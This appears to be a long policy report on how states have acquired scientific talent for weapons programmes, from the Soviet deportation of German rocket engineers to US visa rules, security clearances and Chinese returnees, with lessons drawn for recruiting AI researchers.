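The Soviet Union relied on German experts more than the Western Allies did, and took them by force. Before dawn on 22 October 1946, in an operation code-named Osoaviakhim, soldiers and interpreters woke families across the Soviet zone of Germany and told them to pack. Mick counts some 2,300 experts taken in one night. RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow* describes a planning list of 2,200 names, 1,250 of them in a group covering aircraft, so rocketry was a minor part of the operation. With families, the total number of people taken may have reached 7,000.

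Most of them had already chosen to work for the Soviets. Hungry and unemployed, they had joined Soviet laboratories in Germany, partly because they could stay at home. Few had wanted to go to the Soviet Union, and they saw the deportation as a breach of contract. Some were not the scientists Moscow had most wanted. Helmut Gröttrup, who led the rocket group, was an expert on the V-2's guidance, but von Braun's other senior colleagues had gone west.

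The best account of what the German rocket group contributed is a secret report from Dmitry Ustinov, the Soviet armaments minister, to Lavrenty Beria, the security chief (Ustinov (1951), in *Memorandum of D. F. Ustinov to L. P. Beria*). In 1947 the Germans helped restore the V-2's technical drawings, assemble ten of the rockets from German parts and test them in flight, and Ustinov called their help considerable. Over the next two years they designed four new missiles, the largest meant to carry three tonnes for 3,000 kilometres, but the Soviet Union built none of them. The Germans also made simulators and wind-tunnel instruments, which Soviet engineers used. Ustinov wrote that by October 1951 they were no longer giving substantial help.

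He blamed their long separation from modern science, which his own ministry had imposed. The rocket specialists lived behind barbed wire on an island in Lake Seliger, roughly 300 kilometres from Moscow, and could not test their designs or work with anyone elsewhere. According to Mick, the German specialists' knowledge generally went out of date in this way, until the ministries that employed them thought them too expensive.

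The Germans had also stopped trying. At first many worked hard because they thought success would get them sent home, but when they finished, they received bonuses and new targets. Some on the island began to limit their output as early as 1947 or 1948, and from 1949 many of the leading scientists refused new responsibilities, did only what the rules required and offered no ideas. A few specialists agreed to join a new anti-aircraft missile project, and the authorities kept them for several years after the last of their less cooperative colleagues had left.

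High pay did not secure the full effort of the German specialists in the Soviet Union. The rocket institute gave Germans with doctorates 6,000 roubles a month, as much as Sergei Korolev, who ran its long-range missile design, and more than twice what his deputy earned. Political views did not explain who worked well either. One specialist who said he could not live "among enemies" got a good report for his work, and the aircraft engine designer Ferdinand Brandner, once an ardent Nazi, drove his team hard because he hoped it would get him home. The authorities sometimes punished strikes, but as Mick points out, nobody can tell whether a scientist has run out of ideas or is withholding them.

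Historians still disagree about how much the Germans mattered, and Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* presents both views. Boris Chertok, a Soviet rocket engineer who had recruited Gröttrup, wrote that the R-7, the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missile, bore no German "birth marks". Olaf Przybilski, a historian in Dresden, says the R-7 and the later Soviet Moon rocket both have the cone shape that Gröttrup's team proposed. A shared shape is weak evidence of copying, because engineers working on the same problem often reach similar answers. Chertok's account also calls for some caution, because he belonged to the programme whose originality was in question.

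German specialists probably saved the Soviet Union a few years in copying the V-2, but little time on the rockets that followed. In 1945 the most powerful Soviet rocket engine in service had a thrust of 1.5 tonnes, against 27 for the V-2. Even with German help, the Soviets did not launch a V-2 until October 1947, and one of the first went some 180 kilometres off course. According to War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, those failures kept the Soviet programme heavily dependent on the Germans, especially for guidance.

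### Why the two groups fared so differently

The American team was more skilled as well as willing, so some of the gap between what von Braun and Gröttrup achieved would have existed however their teams were treated. Only a few of the team on the Soviet island had worked at Peenemünde, the centre where the Germans developed the V-2. The comparison is therefore only limited evidence that volunteers succeed and captives fail.

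How states treated the scientists still seems to have mattered a great deal. In 1946, before the deportation, Gröttrup's group had better working conditions than von Braun's, and Gröttrup had more say over his own work, because the Soviet leadership had decided it wanted missiles and the American government had not. At first, von Braun's men in Texas could not leave their post without a military escort. Later, the Americans let the Germans settle, mix with local engineers and build rockets of their own design, whereas the Soviets used the Germans as consultants and had their own people build the rockets.

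Korolev had reasons for that. He had spent years as a prisoner, some of them in a prison laboratory. He wanted to build his own team and regarded the Germans as competitors. In one sense his approach worked. The Soviet Union learned what the Germans already knew, trained its own engineers on it and sent the Germans home. In 1957 it tested an intercontinental missile and launched a satellite, both before the United States did. It had lost the most famous German engineers but was willing to spend heavily on its own.

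### China's talent programmes

China's main recent transfers of scientists have been voluntary, and many of the recruits were its own emigrants. Qian Xuesen, a rocket engineer who went home from America in 1955 and led the Chinese missile programme, was a famous precedent. In 2008 the government began the Thousand Talents Plan, which offered researchers abroad high salaries and laboratory funds. According to a 2019 US Senate investigation, the plan had recruited more than 7,000 people by 2017. Some were later charged in the United States, mostly over ties they had not disclosed.

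In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang studied Young Thousand Talents, a branch of China's Thousand Talents programme for younger scientists. The recruits were very good before they returned but not, as a group, at the very top. After returning, they published more than comparable scientists who had stayed abroad. The extra papers were mainly ones that listed them as last author, a position many sciences reserve for the head of the laboratory. Shi and colleagues attribute the gain largely to bigger teams and more funding. China therefore obtained more research from these people than foreign universities would have, but the study measured research by counting papers, and most of the recruits did civilian work.

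The best-known evidence on weapons is *The Los Alamos Club*, a 2022 report by Strider, an American company that sells intelligence on technology theft to businesses and governments. The report identified at least 162 scientists who had worked at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and then returned to China between 1987 and 2021. It linked some of them to research on hypersonic missiles, warheads that penetrate deep underground, quieter submarines and drones.

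Strider has a commercial interest in alarming its customers, although it worked from public records that others can check. The numbers are also less dramatic than the title, at fewer than five people a year, and only 15 of the 162 had been permanent staff. Los Alamos does a lot of unclassified science, and most visiting and postdoctoral researchers would have worked on that. They may still have brought back valuable habits and contacts. The report can't show how far behind China's weapons would be without them, but China has so many engineers of its own that it would probably have reached the same point somewhat later.

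### Did money matter more than migrants?

The returnees had larger budgets, so money rather than the migrants may explain the gains in all of these cases. For the United States, the strongest evidence for this is *Inventing the Endless Frontier* (Gross and Sampat, 2020). It studies the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency that paid for radar, mass-produced penicillin and early work on the atomic bomb. The agency signed more than 2,200 research contracts worth about $7.4 billion in 2020 dollars, between 10 and 100 times what the government had been spending on science.

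Gross and Sampat compared American patenting with British and French patenting across fields of technology, grouped by how much wartime work each field had received. In the quarter of fields with the most wartime work, US patenting by 1970 was more than 50 per cent higher than in either country, relative to pre-war levels. Inside the United States, patenting in the places favoured for wartime work rose during the war, fell back when it ended, and then grew for decades. Most of this growth came from outside the firms and inventors who had held the contracts, as universities, federal laboratories and new companies grew up around them, mainly in places that were already strong.

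This 50 per cent and Moser and colleagues' 31 per cent do not show that money mattered more than the émigrés, because the two figures cover different fields and use different baselines. The wartime contracts had their main effect in electronics and mechanical engineering, while the émigré study is about chemistry. Each estimate may also include some of the effect of the other cause. The 31 per cent is not adjusted for wartime contracts, so if more of that money went to the émigrés' fields, some of its effect would be attributed to the émigrés. Gross and Sampat compare the United States with two countries that received fewer refugees overall, though Britain took in as many of the dismissed chemists as America did.

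Their history of the agency suggests how money and migration fit together. By the autumn of 1941, before the United States had entered the war, the agency's research already involved 78 per cent of the country's top physicists and 52 per cent of its top chemists. Even with more money, the agency could not have found many more physicists of that quality in time. In a project that had to finish within four years, people who arrived already trained mattered out of proportion to their number. Over twenty years, a state can pay to train people, and money probably mattered more than migration did. Korolev's programme fits this too, since it needed the Germans in 1947 but could do without them a few years later.

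### What carries over to AI

The refugee chemists' influence on others probably has a parallel in AI. AI also depends on a fairly small number of people who know how to do something new and on many more who learn from them, so one arriving expert may be worth several hires. But the chemists' effect took decades to peak, so a state that expects a contest in AI to be decided in a few years would gain mainly from the newcomers' own work.

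The German specialists on their island were cut off from the rest of their field and were of little use within five years. AI changes much faster than rocketry did in the 1940s, so if a government moved AI researchers into a sealed facility to keep their work secret, their knowledge could be out of date within a year or two, even if they were willing to be there. Reluctant researchers could also keep ideas for improvements to themselves. A laboratory can measure how well a finished model performs, but it has no test for whether researchers are withholding ideas.

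Other parts of this history are poor guides to recruiting AI researchers today. In 1945 the Allies could hire leading engineers with food, housing and a promise of work, because Germany had collapsed. AI researchers now have some of the best-paid jobs in the world and are unlikely to be recruited on such terms. The émigré physicists also had a personal reason to build a weapon against the government that had driven them out. Few foreign AI researchers are in that position, and some have family in the country their new employer would be arming against.

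Seizing people is also less necessary now, because a copied AI model works without the people who made it. Even with V-2 parts, drawings and the engineers to explain them, the Soviets needed more than two years to launch one. But a state that wants a better model than the one it copied still needs researchers and has to let them test their ideas, which the Soviets did not let Gröttrup do.

The largest difference is who does the recruiting. Paperclip and Osoaviakhim were military operations, and Chinese ministries ran the Thousand Talents Plan. American AI companies hire from all over the world for commercial reasons, so the United States gains foreign researchers without organising the recruitment, provided it lets them enter and stay.

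## How far does immigration policy set the supply of researchers?

Immigration policy strongly affects how many new AI researchers the United States gains each year, because foreign students earn most American doctorates in computer science. It changes the total number of researchers much more slowly, since most foreign researchers already in the country stay. Changes in visa rules take longest to affect defence programmes that need US citizens, often more than a decade.

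### How much of the workforce comes from abroad

Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* lists estimates of the American AI workforce ranging from 40,300, the government's count of computer and information research scientists, to 285,235, a property firm's count of AI jobs.

The newest official figures are in *STEM Talent*, part of a 2026 report by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. In 2023, 57 per cent of computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates working in the United States were born abroad, compared with 49 per cent of those with master's degrees and under a quarter of those with only a bachelor's. The category includes statisticians and others who do not work on AI, but an older CSET estimate similarly put the foreign-born share of the American AI workforce at more than half.

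Estimates of how much US defence relies on immigrants depend on who counts as a defence worker. *Meeting US Defense Science and Engineering Workforce Needs* (Nice, 2024) reports that foreign-born people make up 37 per cent of workers with advanced degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics on projects funded by the Department of Defense, compared with 14 per cent of the population. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) gives 50 per cent for the wider defence industrial base, against 34 per cent elsewhere. The wider group probably includes many people who work on civilian products. Both estimates come from researchers at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that campaigns for more skilled immigration. They are still plausible, because official data put the foreign-born share of all science and engineering workers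 at 39 per cent for those with master's degrees and 46 per cent for those with doctorates.

Many researchers born abroad are now American citizens. Of every 100 computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates, about 43 were born in the United States, 28 have become citizens and 29 are not citizens. The worked example of a battlefield project open only to citizens assumed that 81 per cent of skilled people were citizens. Using the 71 per cent implied by these figures reduces the usable pool from about 3,400 people to 3,000.

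Defence projects rely even more on immigrants who have become citizens. *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy* (Neufeld, 2025) reports that more than 100,000 immigrants work on projects funded by the defence department, and that 85 per cent of the highly skilled ones have naturalised. About half of all foreign-born computer scientists with doctorates have naturalised (28 ÷ 57). Citizenship rules for classified work probably explain much of the difference.

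Foreign students also make up most of the newcomers to the field. American universities awarded 2,982 doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, 61 per cent of them to people on temporary visas. According to NCSES, between 75 and 80 per cent of such graduates are still in the country after about five years. If that rate holds and all the other graduates stay, the United States gains roughly 2,600 people with new computer science doctorates a year, about 1,400 of them foreign. A one-third fall in foreign students would cut the annual gain by about 18 per cent, unless universities gave the places to Americans. The effect would take years to show, because doctoral students already enrolled would continue to graduate.

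### Leading Chinese researchers have mostly stayed

China is the largest source of foreign doctoral students in American science and engineering, so the United States has more to lose if Chinese researchers go home than if those from any other country do. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) checked whether they had left.

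One study started with 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. It used the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for country of origin. Among them, 100 had first degrees from China and were at American institutions in 2019. Eighty-seven of these were still at American institutions in 2025, 10 had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 had gone elsewhere. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

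The sample is small, so the true share leaving for China could plausibly be from 5 to 18 per cent. Even 18 per cent would be modest for six years that included a pandemic, prosecutions of Chinese-born academics and new visa restrictions.

However, a head count gives every departure the same weight, and most of the ten who went to China did well there. Two founded start-ups, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, and his company, Moonshot AI, makes the Kimi models. Some American start-ups have built products on Kimi and other Chinese open-weight models.

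The study followed people who were already in the United States, so it can't show how many never came. For that, Sheehan and Zhuang compared two samples of NeurIPS authors:

| Share of authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% |

They conclude that a larger share of talented Chinese researchers now stay in China, and this is probably right. In 2019, 37 per cent of the authors with Chinese first degrees worked in China. The later sample has no such figure, but if almost everyone at a Chinese institution had studied in China, and "nearly half" means 48 per cent, the share had risen to about 58 per cent (28 ÷ 48).

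That doesn't necessarily mean fewer came to America. On the same assumptions, authors who had studied in China but worked elsewhere made up about 18 per cent of all authors in 2019 and 20 per cent in 2022. The number who stayed in China grew much faster.

The United States is attracting about as many Chinese doctoral students as it did in 2019, while China produces many more able researchers. American universities had about 39,500 Chinese doctoral students in science and engineering in 2019 and 38,400 in 2025. Over the same period, the number from countries other than China and India rose by a third. These figures cover all of science and engineering, so enrolment among the best AI students could still have fallen.

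### Why other counts show a wave of returns

*China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, gives a much gloomier picture for the United States. It summarises a 2026 working paper that found that 31 scientists returned to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. Nearly 10,000 returned over the whole period, more than half of them from the United States.

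The working paper used more than 600,000 papers in highly selective journals. It inferred ethnicity from names and counted a return whenever an ethnically Chinese scientist's affiliation changed from a foreign institution to one in China.

The two studies differ mainly because they cover different fields. The returnee count is based on journals in chemistry, physics, life sciences and general science, so it provides almost no evidence about AI. Pay may explain part of the difference between the fields. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that Silicon Valley often pays two or three times what China's large technology companies do. A chemist who depends on university laboratories and grants has less reason to stay in the United States when China offers a bigger laboratory.

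The studies also measure different things. Carnegie's figure is the share of a fixed group that left, whereas the Stanford figure is a yearly total, which can rise because more Chinese scientists are abroad. Part of the rise may also come from the method, which misses scientists who stopped publishing in elite journals after they went home. China-based authors contributed to about 4 per cent of the papers in these journals in 2003 and 27 per cent in 2022, so returnees became easier to find.

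In the Stanford data, the more highly cited half of Chinese scientists in the United States became more likely to return, relative to the other half, by about 3 percentage points between 2003 and 2022. Almost all of that change came from chemistry. These data don't support the claim that the best researchers stay and the rest go home.

Most Chinese scientists trained in America stay for at least a few years after graduating. NCSES found that about 84 per cent of those who earned science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019 were still in the United States in 2023. The equivalent figure in the early 2000s was above 90 per cent, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions.

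Visa policy causes only some of the departures. They accelerated after the China Initiative began in 2018, but family matters too. Kim's *Coming Home*, a post for a think tank on US–China relations, cites a survey in which 41 per cent of Chinese graduate students planning to return gave family reunification as their main reason. Many are only children with ageing parents in China, and a more generous visa wouldn't change that.

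Returning scientists can also improve the work of local scientists in China, much as the refugee chemists strengthened American chemistry. The working paper found that the quality of local scientists, as measured by citations, rose by about 8 per cent in the year they first worked with a returnee and by about 15 per cent three years later. It is unclear whether this would happen in AI, where many of the best researchers work for competing companies.

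### The route from student to permanent resident

Foreign AI researchers usually enter the United States as students. After graduating, they can work for up to three years under Optional Practical Training (OPT). To stay longer, most need an H-1B visa, a temporary permit for skilled workers. Private employers enter a lottery for 85,000 of these visas a year, while universities are exempt from the limit. The last step is permanent residence, known as a green card.

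The tightest limit is on green cards. Neufeld explains that the law allows about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, and more than half go to workers' spouses and children. A per-country limit makes the wait far longer for Indian and Chinese applicants. In 2020, the projected wait in the main category for people with advanced degrees was 195 years for Indians and 18 years for Chinese, while most other nationalities had no wait.

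Neufeld cites a 2018 study by Khosla, which followed doctoral graduates and found that each extra year of delay lowered the share who stayed by more than 5 percentage points. Another study he cites found that after the H-1B limit began to restrict visas in 2004, foreign graduates became more likely to take university jobs, even outside their field. Visa rules can therefore reduce a state's military AI capability even if no one leaves, because a researcher who stays at a university for the visa may publish useful work but isn't helping to build the commercial models that the Pentagon buys.

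### The 2020 bar on students with military links

On 29 May 2020, President Trump barred certain Chinese graduate students and researchers, but not undergraduates, from student and exchange visas. According to CSET's *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, the ban applies to people with ties to any organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which civilian institutions share technology with the armed forces. The American Institute of Physics reported that a past job, degree or research post at such an organisation was enough to bar someone.

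For example, the bar kept out a fifth-year doctoral student working on AI in transport, who had lived in the United States since 2018. She visited her family in China and could not get a visa to return. But the American Council on Education, which represents universities, told The PIE News that it understood the bar affected only a small number of graduate students.

The bar's effect on enrolment is hard to isolate. Chinese doctoral enrolment in science and engineering fell by 6 per cent in 2020, but the pandemic also reduced enrolment from countries other than China and India. Enrolment from those other countries then recovered and grew, while Chinese enrolment did not. The bar may be one cause, along with prosecutions, China's own travel restrictions and better universities at home. The Niskanen Center's *How will revoking Chinese student visas actually work* suggests that Chinese students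 have probably also avoided sensitive subjects. If so, the number of refused visas understates the bar's effect.

### The $100,000 fee

In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions. Guidance a month later limited the fee to workers outside the United States, so it did not cover most AI researchers, who apply after studying in the country.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model (2026), a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used data on fiscal 2024 applications to estimate whom the fee would affect. The fee would have applied to 60 per cent of all applications, but to only 16 per cent of those for Chinese nationals and 6.5 per cent of those for former foreign students in America. Based on the same figures, it would have affected about one in six applicants with doctorates. It would have applied mainly to technology workers with bachelor's degrees, 82 per cent of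 whom were Indian.

A second change helped researchers by giving better-paid jobs up to four entries in the visa lottery instead of one, starting in spring 2026. Penn Wharton simulated the two changes together and found that, under current wage rules, the share of visas going to people with doctorates would rise from 5.7 to about 7.9 per cent, or roughly 1,900 more people a year across all subjects.

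The early results broadly fit the model. Consulates received 91 per cent fewer H-1B petitions between September 2025 and May 2026 than a year earlier, according to Forum Together (2026), an immigration advocacy group. Bloomberg Government's *Workers’ H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework* reported a projection that lottery entries would fall by up to 43 per cent. Yet employers applied for enough visas to fill all 85,000 places. The Center for Immigration Studies, which favours less immigration, points out in *$100K H-1B Entry Fee Did Not Reduce H-1B Visas* that the number issued did not change.

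For AI, the fee probably changed who came more than how many people came. Hiring a promising engineer directly from Bangalore became harder, while getting a visa became easier for a recent Stanford graduate. A laboratory that wanted a famous researcher from abroad could still use the O-1A visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has no annual limit.

### What changed in 2026

Courts have since stopped several of the restrictions. According to AIP's *Visa and immigration policy*, a judge in Washington upheld the $100,000 fee in December 2025, but a Massachusetts court ruled in June 2026 that it was an unlawful tax. Trump extended the fee for another year in September. Another judge blocked it twelve days later, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) suspended it while the litigation continues.

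For decades foreign students could stay in the United States for as long as their studies lasted. In July 2026 DHS issued a rule that would have limited each stay to four years unless the department granted an extension, and would have barred graduate students from changing programme or university. Students needing longer would have had to apply and pay (Milliken 2026, *Policy primer*). Many doctorates take more than four years, so the rule would have added an obstacle partway through many research careers. A judge blocked it the day before it was due to start and struck it down on 16 November (Boston University's *Federal Actions*).

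Two proposals could do more damage to the supply of AI researchers than the original fee did. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every petition under the annual limit, including those for graduates already in the country. Universities would not have to pay it, which would give foreign researchers another reason to stay in academia. The second proposal would charge universities $70,000 for each graduate who applies to work under OPT and $30,000 for each extension, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *U.S. Immigration Policy & Regulatory Updates*. An engineer who worked for the full three years would cost the university $100,000. A frontier laboratory might pay that for a good researcher, but few universities would pay it for a former student to work elsewhere.

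New international enrolment fell by 17 per cent in the 2025–26 academic year, according to the Association of American Universities' *Policy actions against international students* (2026). According to NCSES, the loss in science and engineering was almost entirely among master's students, whose numbers fell by 24 per cent, and above all among Indians, whose numbers fell by 39 per cent. Doctoral enrolment rose slightly. Most of these students had made their choice before the $100,000 fee existed, so it can't have caused much of the decline. Tighter visa checks, travel bans and a weaker job market for programmers are more likely causes.

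The drop matters more for ordinary AI engineering than for frontier research. If Ding is right that countries benefit most from a broad pool of competent engineers, losing tens of thousands of master's students in computing could harm a country more than losing a few leading scientists.

China made entry easier in October 2025 by introducing the K visa, which lets foreign STEM professionals come without an employer's sponsorship. Kim presents it as a competitor to the H-1B but gives no figures for its use. Chinese citizens don't need a visa to go home, so the K visa can't explain the returns that worry Americans most. It could draw Indian or Pakistani engineers who would otherwise have gone to America.

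China now also requires its own senior AI researchers and executives to tell the government before they travel abroad, according to Myers (2026), a short policy paper. Myers suggests that this may discourage young Chinese researchers from returning, for fear that they could never leave again.

### More researchers, and more risk

People who favour admitting more foreign researchers argue that these researchers enlarge the pool and build the companies the military buys from. Immigrants helped found two thirds of the start-ups on a 2019 list of the 50 most promising American AI companies, according to the Institute for Progress's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025). Many foreign researchers can contribute without a clearance, because the military buys the finished model. The Institute for Progress also wants the Department of Defense to recruit directly from Chinese AI laboratories,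 much as the United States recruited German engineers through Project Paperclip. The department has shown little interest in recruiting abroad, and uses only about 30 of the 100 special visas it has each year for researchers on its cooperative projects.

Critics reply that some of these people will take American technology home. Senator Tom Cotton responded to the 2020 bar by proposing to keep most Chinese nationals out of graduate study in any STEM subject. The National Academies accept that a foreign government could recruit or coerce people to obtain knowledge, and that the danger is real because the most talented people come. But they distinguish stealing trade secrets, which is a crime, from going home with what one has learned, which is part of any system of international education. Wang Huanyu, an Apple chip designer who moved to a university in Wuhan in 2024, took three years of experience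 with him, and Kim does not suggest that he took anything else.

Stay rates give a rough way to weigh these arguments. If the United States had barred every Chinese doctoral student, it would have lost about 84 people who stayed for every 16 who left. On those numbers, a complete bar makes sense only if the average person who leaves does more than five times as much harm as the average person who stays does good. Someone like Yang Zhilin might do that much harm, but the typical graduate who leaves almost certainly does not. The comparison leaves out espionage by people who remain, which would strengthen the critics' case, and the fact that most of the students turned away would work in China instead, which would weaken it.

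A narrower bar on foreign students could be more likely to succeed if students from military-linked universities are more likely to go home or pass on what they learn. The 2020 bar is aimed at such students, but it depends on where they studied or worked rather than what they study, so it can exclude someone whose research has no military use.

The critics also object that many foreign researchers can't do classified work. That is true of the 29% of computer scientists with doctorates who aren't citizens, but for most of those who stay the obstacle is temporary, provided they can get a green card, because they can normally become citizens five years later. An Indian engineer who arrived as a student, got an H-1B visa and joined the green card queue in 2015 may never get one, while a classmate from Norway could already be a citizen with a clearance. Neufeld therefore argues that Congress should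 exempt people with STEM doctorates from the green card limits. That would increase the number of researchers who can do classified work without admitting more students, though a change in 2027 would produce few new citizens before 2032.

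## What does security screening cost a defence programme?

Security screening in the United States shuts foreign citizens out of nearly all classified work on military AI and makes most other applicants wait six to eight months. It also deters an unknown number of people from applying. But it lowers the risk of an insider like Klaus Fuchs, whose spying helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb.

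### How an American clearance works

A person needs a government agency or a company with classified work to sponsor them for a US security clearance. A 1995 executive order limits full clearances to citizens, but a foreigner with rare expertise can get a limited authorisation, normally no higher than Secret, the level below Top Secret.

The applicant fills in a form of more than 100 pages covering past addresses, debts, drug use, foreign relatives and travel. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then checks records and, for Top Secret, interviews people who know the applicant. Finally, an official weighs the findings against 13 guidelines, which include foreign influence and money troubles. This last step, called adjudication, now takes longer than the investigation. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, published the average times in days that DCSA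 gave an industry committee in 2026:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

Official reports have also given much shorter times. For January to March 2026, the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives 44 days for Secret investigations and 57 for Top Secret, which it calls the fastest in over a decade. But these figures cover only the investigation and leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

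If the fastest nine tenths of Top Secret investigations average 57 days and all of them average 97, the slowest tenth must average about 457 days ((97 − 0.9 × 57) ÷ 0.1). This estimate is rough, because the figures come from different periods and the higher ones cover only contractors' staff. Naturalised researchers with family abroad are probably over-represented among the slow cases, since foreign relatives take longer to check.

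Congress's auditor, the GAO, found errors in the government's timeliness statistics, including a calculation error by DCSA, and found that nobody measures the waiting time at the start of cases. DCSA is trying to use AI to speed up its checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports large time savings in its headline, but faster checks would not shorten the four months of adjudication.

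### What foreign staff may see without a clearance

Export rules also limit foreign researchers who never handle classified documents. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains the "deemed export" rule, under which showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents, so it mainly affects people on temporary visas. Research intended for open publication is mostly exempt, which is one reason universities insist on the freedom to publish.

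A company can apply for a licence for each foreign employee who needs controlled material, and must keep that employee away from it until the government decides. Exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. The stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover weapons and related technical data, and the government's policy under them is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

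AI makes these rules harder to apply. An aircraft maker can lock a controlled drawing in a cabinet, but a laboratory does not always know what an unreleased model will produce when asked about weapons. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* therefore recommends logging staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. It suggests excluding Chinese nationals from tests designed to draw out weapons information, while leaving them general access to the model.

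### Excluded, delayed and deterred

The citizenship rule causes the largest measurable loss, because it excludes about three in ten computer scientists with doctorates before any individual examination. Relatively few applicants fail that examination.

Delay does less harm per person but affects everyone. If an engineer stays in a job for three years and spends the first 243 days waiting, the project loses 22 per cent of that time. To keep 100 cleared engineers at work, it would have to employ about 128. The real loss is usually smaller, because people can do unclassified work while they wait, DCSA can grant interim clearances, and some recruits already hold a clearance. But if a developer will replace a model within a year, an engineer who starts eight months late may miss most of the model's useful life.

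Delays can also affect people who already have clearances. The government now checks cleared workers continuously, including about 984,000 in industry. An unresolved alert can keep someone from moving to a new contract, and contractors have complained to DCSA that they have no reliable timeline for resolving alerts.

Third, screening deters some people from applying. This loss is the hardest to count because clearance statistics don't include them. Many of them would probably have been easy to hire, since in the survey by Aiken and colleagues clearance mainly bothered people who favoured defence work. Some probably rule themselves out by mistake. For example, they may have smoked cannabis, which is legal in California but not under federal law, and assume that admitting it would end their application.

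### Fuchs and the case for screening

Fuchs was a German Communist who fled to Britain in 1933. MI5, the British security service, had a 1934 report on his politics, but it came from a consul of the Nazi government, and MI5 gave it little weight. Britain needed physicists, so it let him join its bomb project in 1941 and made him a citizen the following year. When he went to America with a British team, the Americans relied on Britain's assurances and did not investigate him themselves. He passed secrets to the Soviet Union until 1949 and confessed in January 1950.

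Historians commonly estimate that spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two on its first bomb. The Fuchs case also damaged Britain's hopes of renewing nuclear cooperation with the United States, which did not fully resume until 1958. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union more than most researchers contribute to their own side, which is the strongest argument for screening.

A citizenship rule would not have caught the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs, who was a British citizen by the time he reached Los Alamos. It would not have caught Theodore Hall either, a physicist from New York who was 19 when he gave the Soviet Union a separate account of the plutonium bomb from inside the laboratory. A closer look at Fuchs's politics might have kept him out. But Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, also had Communist friends and relatives, and Army security officers had advised against clearing him. General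 Leslie Groves, who ran the project, overruled them. Stricter screening could have excluded Oppenheimer, whose leadership was central to the laboratory's success, along with Fuchs.

An example shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose ten of 10,000 applicants are spies, and a check catches eight of them but also rejects 5 per cent of the honest applicants. It turns away about 500 honest people, or roughly 62 for every spy it stops. The check is worthwhile if one spy does more harm than 62 ordinary researchers do good, as Fuchs surely did. It is not worthwhile for work that a rival could read about in a journal a few months later. How strict the screening should be therefore depends on what a job gives access to.

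### Britain's rules

Fuchs's confession and the 1951 defection of the diplomats Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean led Britain to introduce "positive vetting" in 1952. Until then, officials had mostly checked existing files for damaging information about a person. Under the new system they had to investigate people in the most sensitive posts.

Today's British system resembles the American one but has no general citizenship requirement. Applicants usually need to have lived in the country for about five years for Security Check, roughly equivalent to Secret, and ten for Developed Vetting, the highest common level. Some posts are open only to British citizens, and projects that use American secrets may be too. Even so, an Indian machine-learning engineer who has worked in Cambridge for five years can be eligible for a clearance they could not normally get in Boston. Britain has similar delays.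 The National Audit Office reported in 2023 that the vetting agency had been missing its targets for the highest clearances.

Britain also screens unclassified research by subject. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, most foreign students and researchers need a certificate to work on listed sensitive subjects, though nationals of close partners such as the United States and Japan are exempt. Because the scheme is based on the research subject, it should turn away fewer people whose research is harmless than the American bar of 2020, which is based on where a person studied.

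### Qian Xuesen

Qian came from China to the United States to study in 1935, took a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and helped start the rocket research that became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He held a security clearance during the war. In 1945 the American military sent him to Germany, where he questioned Wernher von Braun. He applied for American citizenship in 1949.

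On 6 June 1950, four months after Britain arrested Fuchs, FBI agents asked Qian whether he had joined the Communist Party in the 1930s. He denied it, but the Army withdrew his clearance. He could no longer do much of the work he knew best, and he decided to go back to China.

The government then stopped him from leaving. Customs officers seized his books and papers, and immigration officers locked him up for about two weeks. Officials ordered him deported as a former Communist but delayed it because he knew too much about rockets. He spent the next five years at Caltech, doing theoretical work under restrictions on his movements. The United States let him sail in September 1955, after talks with China about Americans held there. Dan Kimball, who had been a senior Navy official in 1950, called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

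In 1956 Qian proposed a missile programme to China's leaders and became head of the academy they set up to run it. China fired a copy of a Soviet missile in 1960 and its own medium-range design in 1964. It launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966 and its first satellite in 1970.

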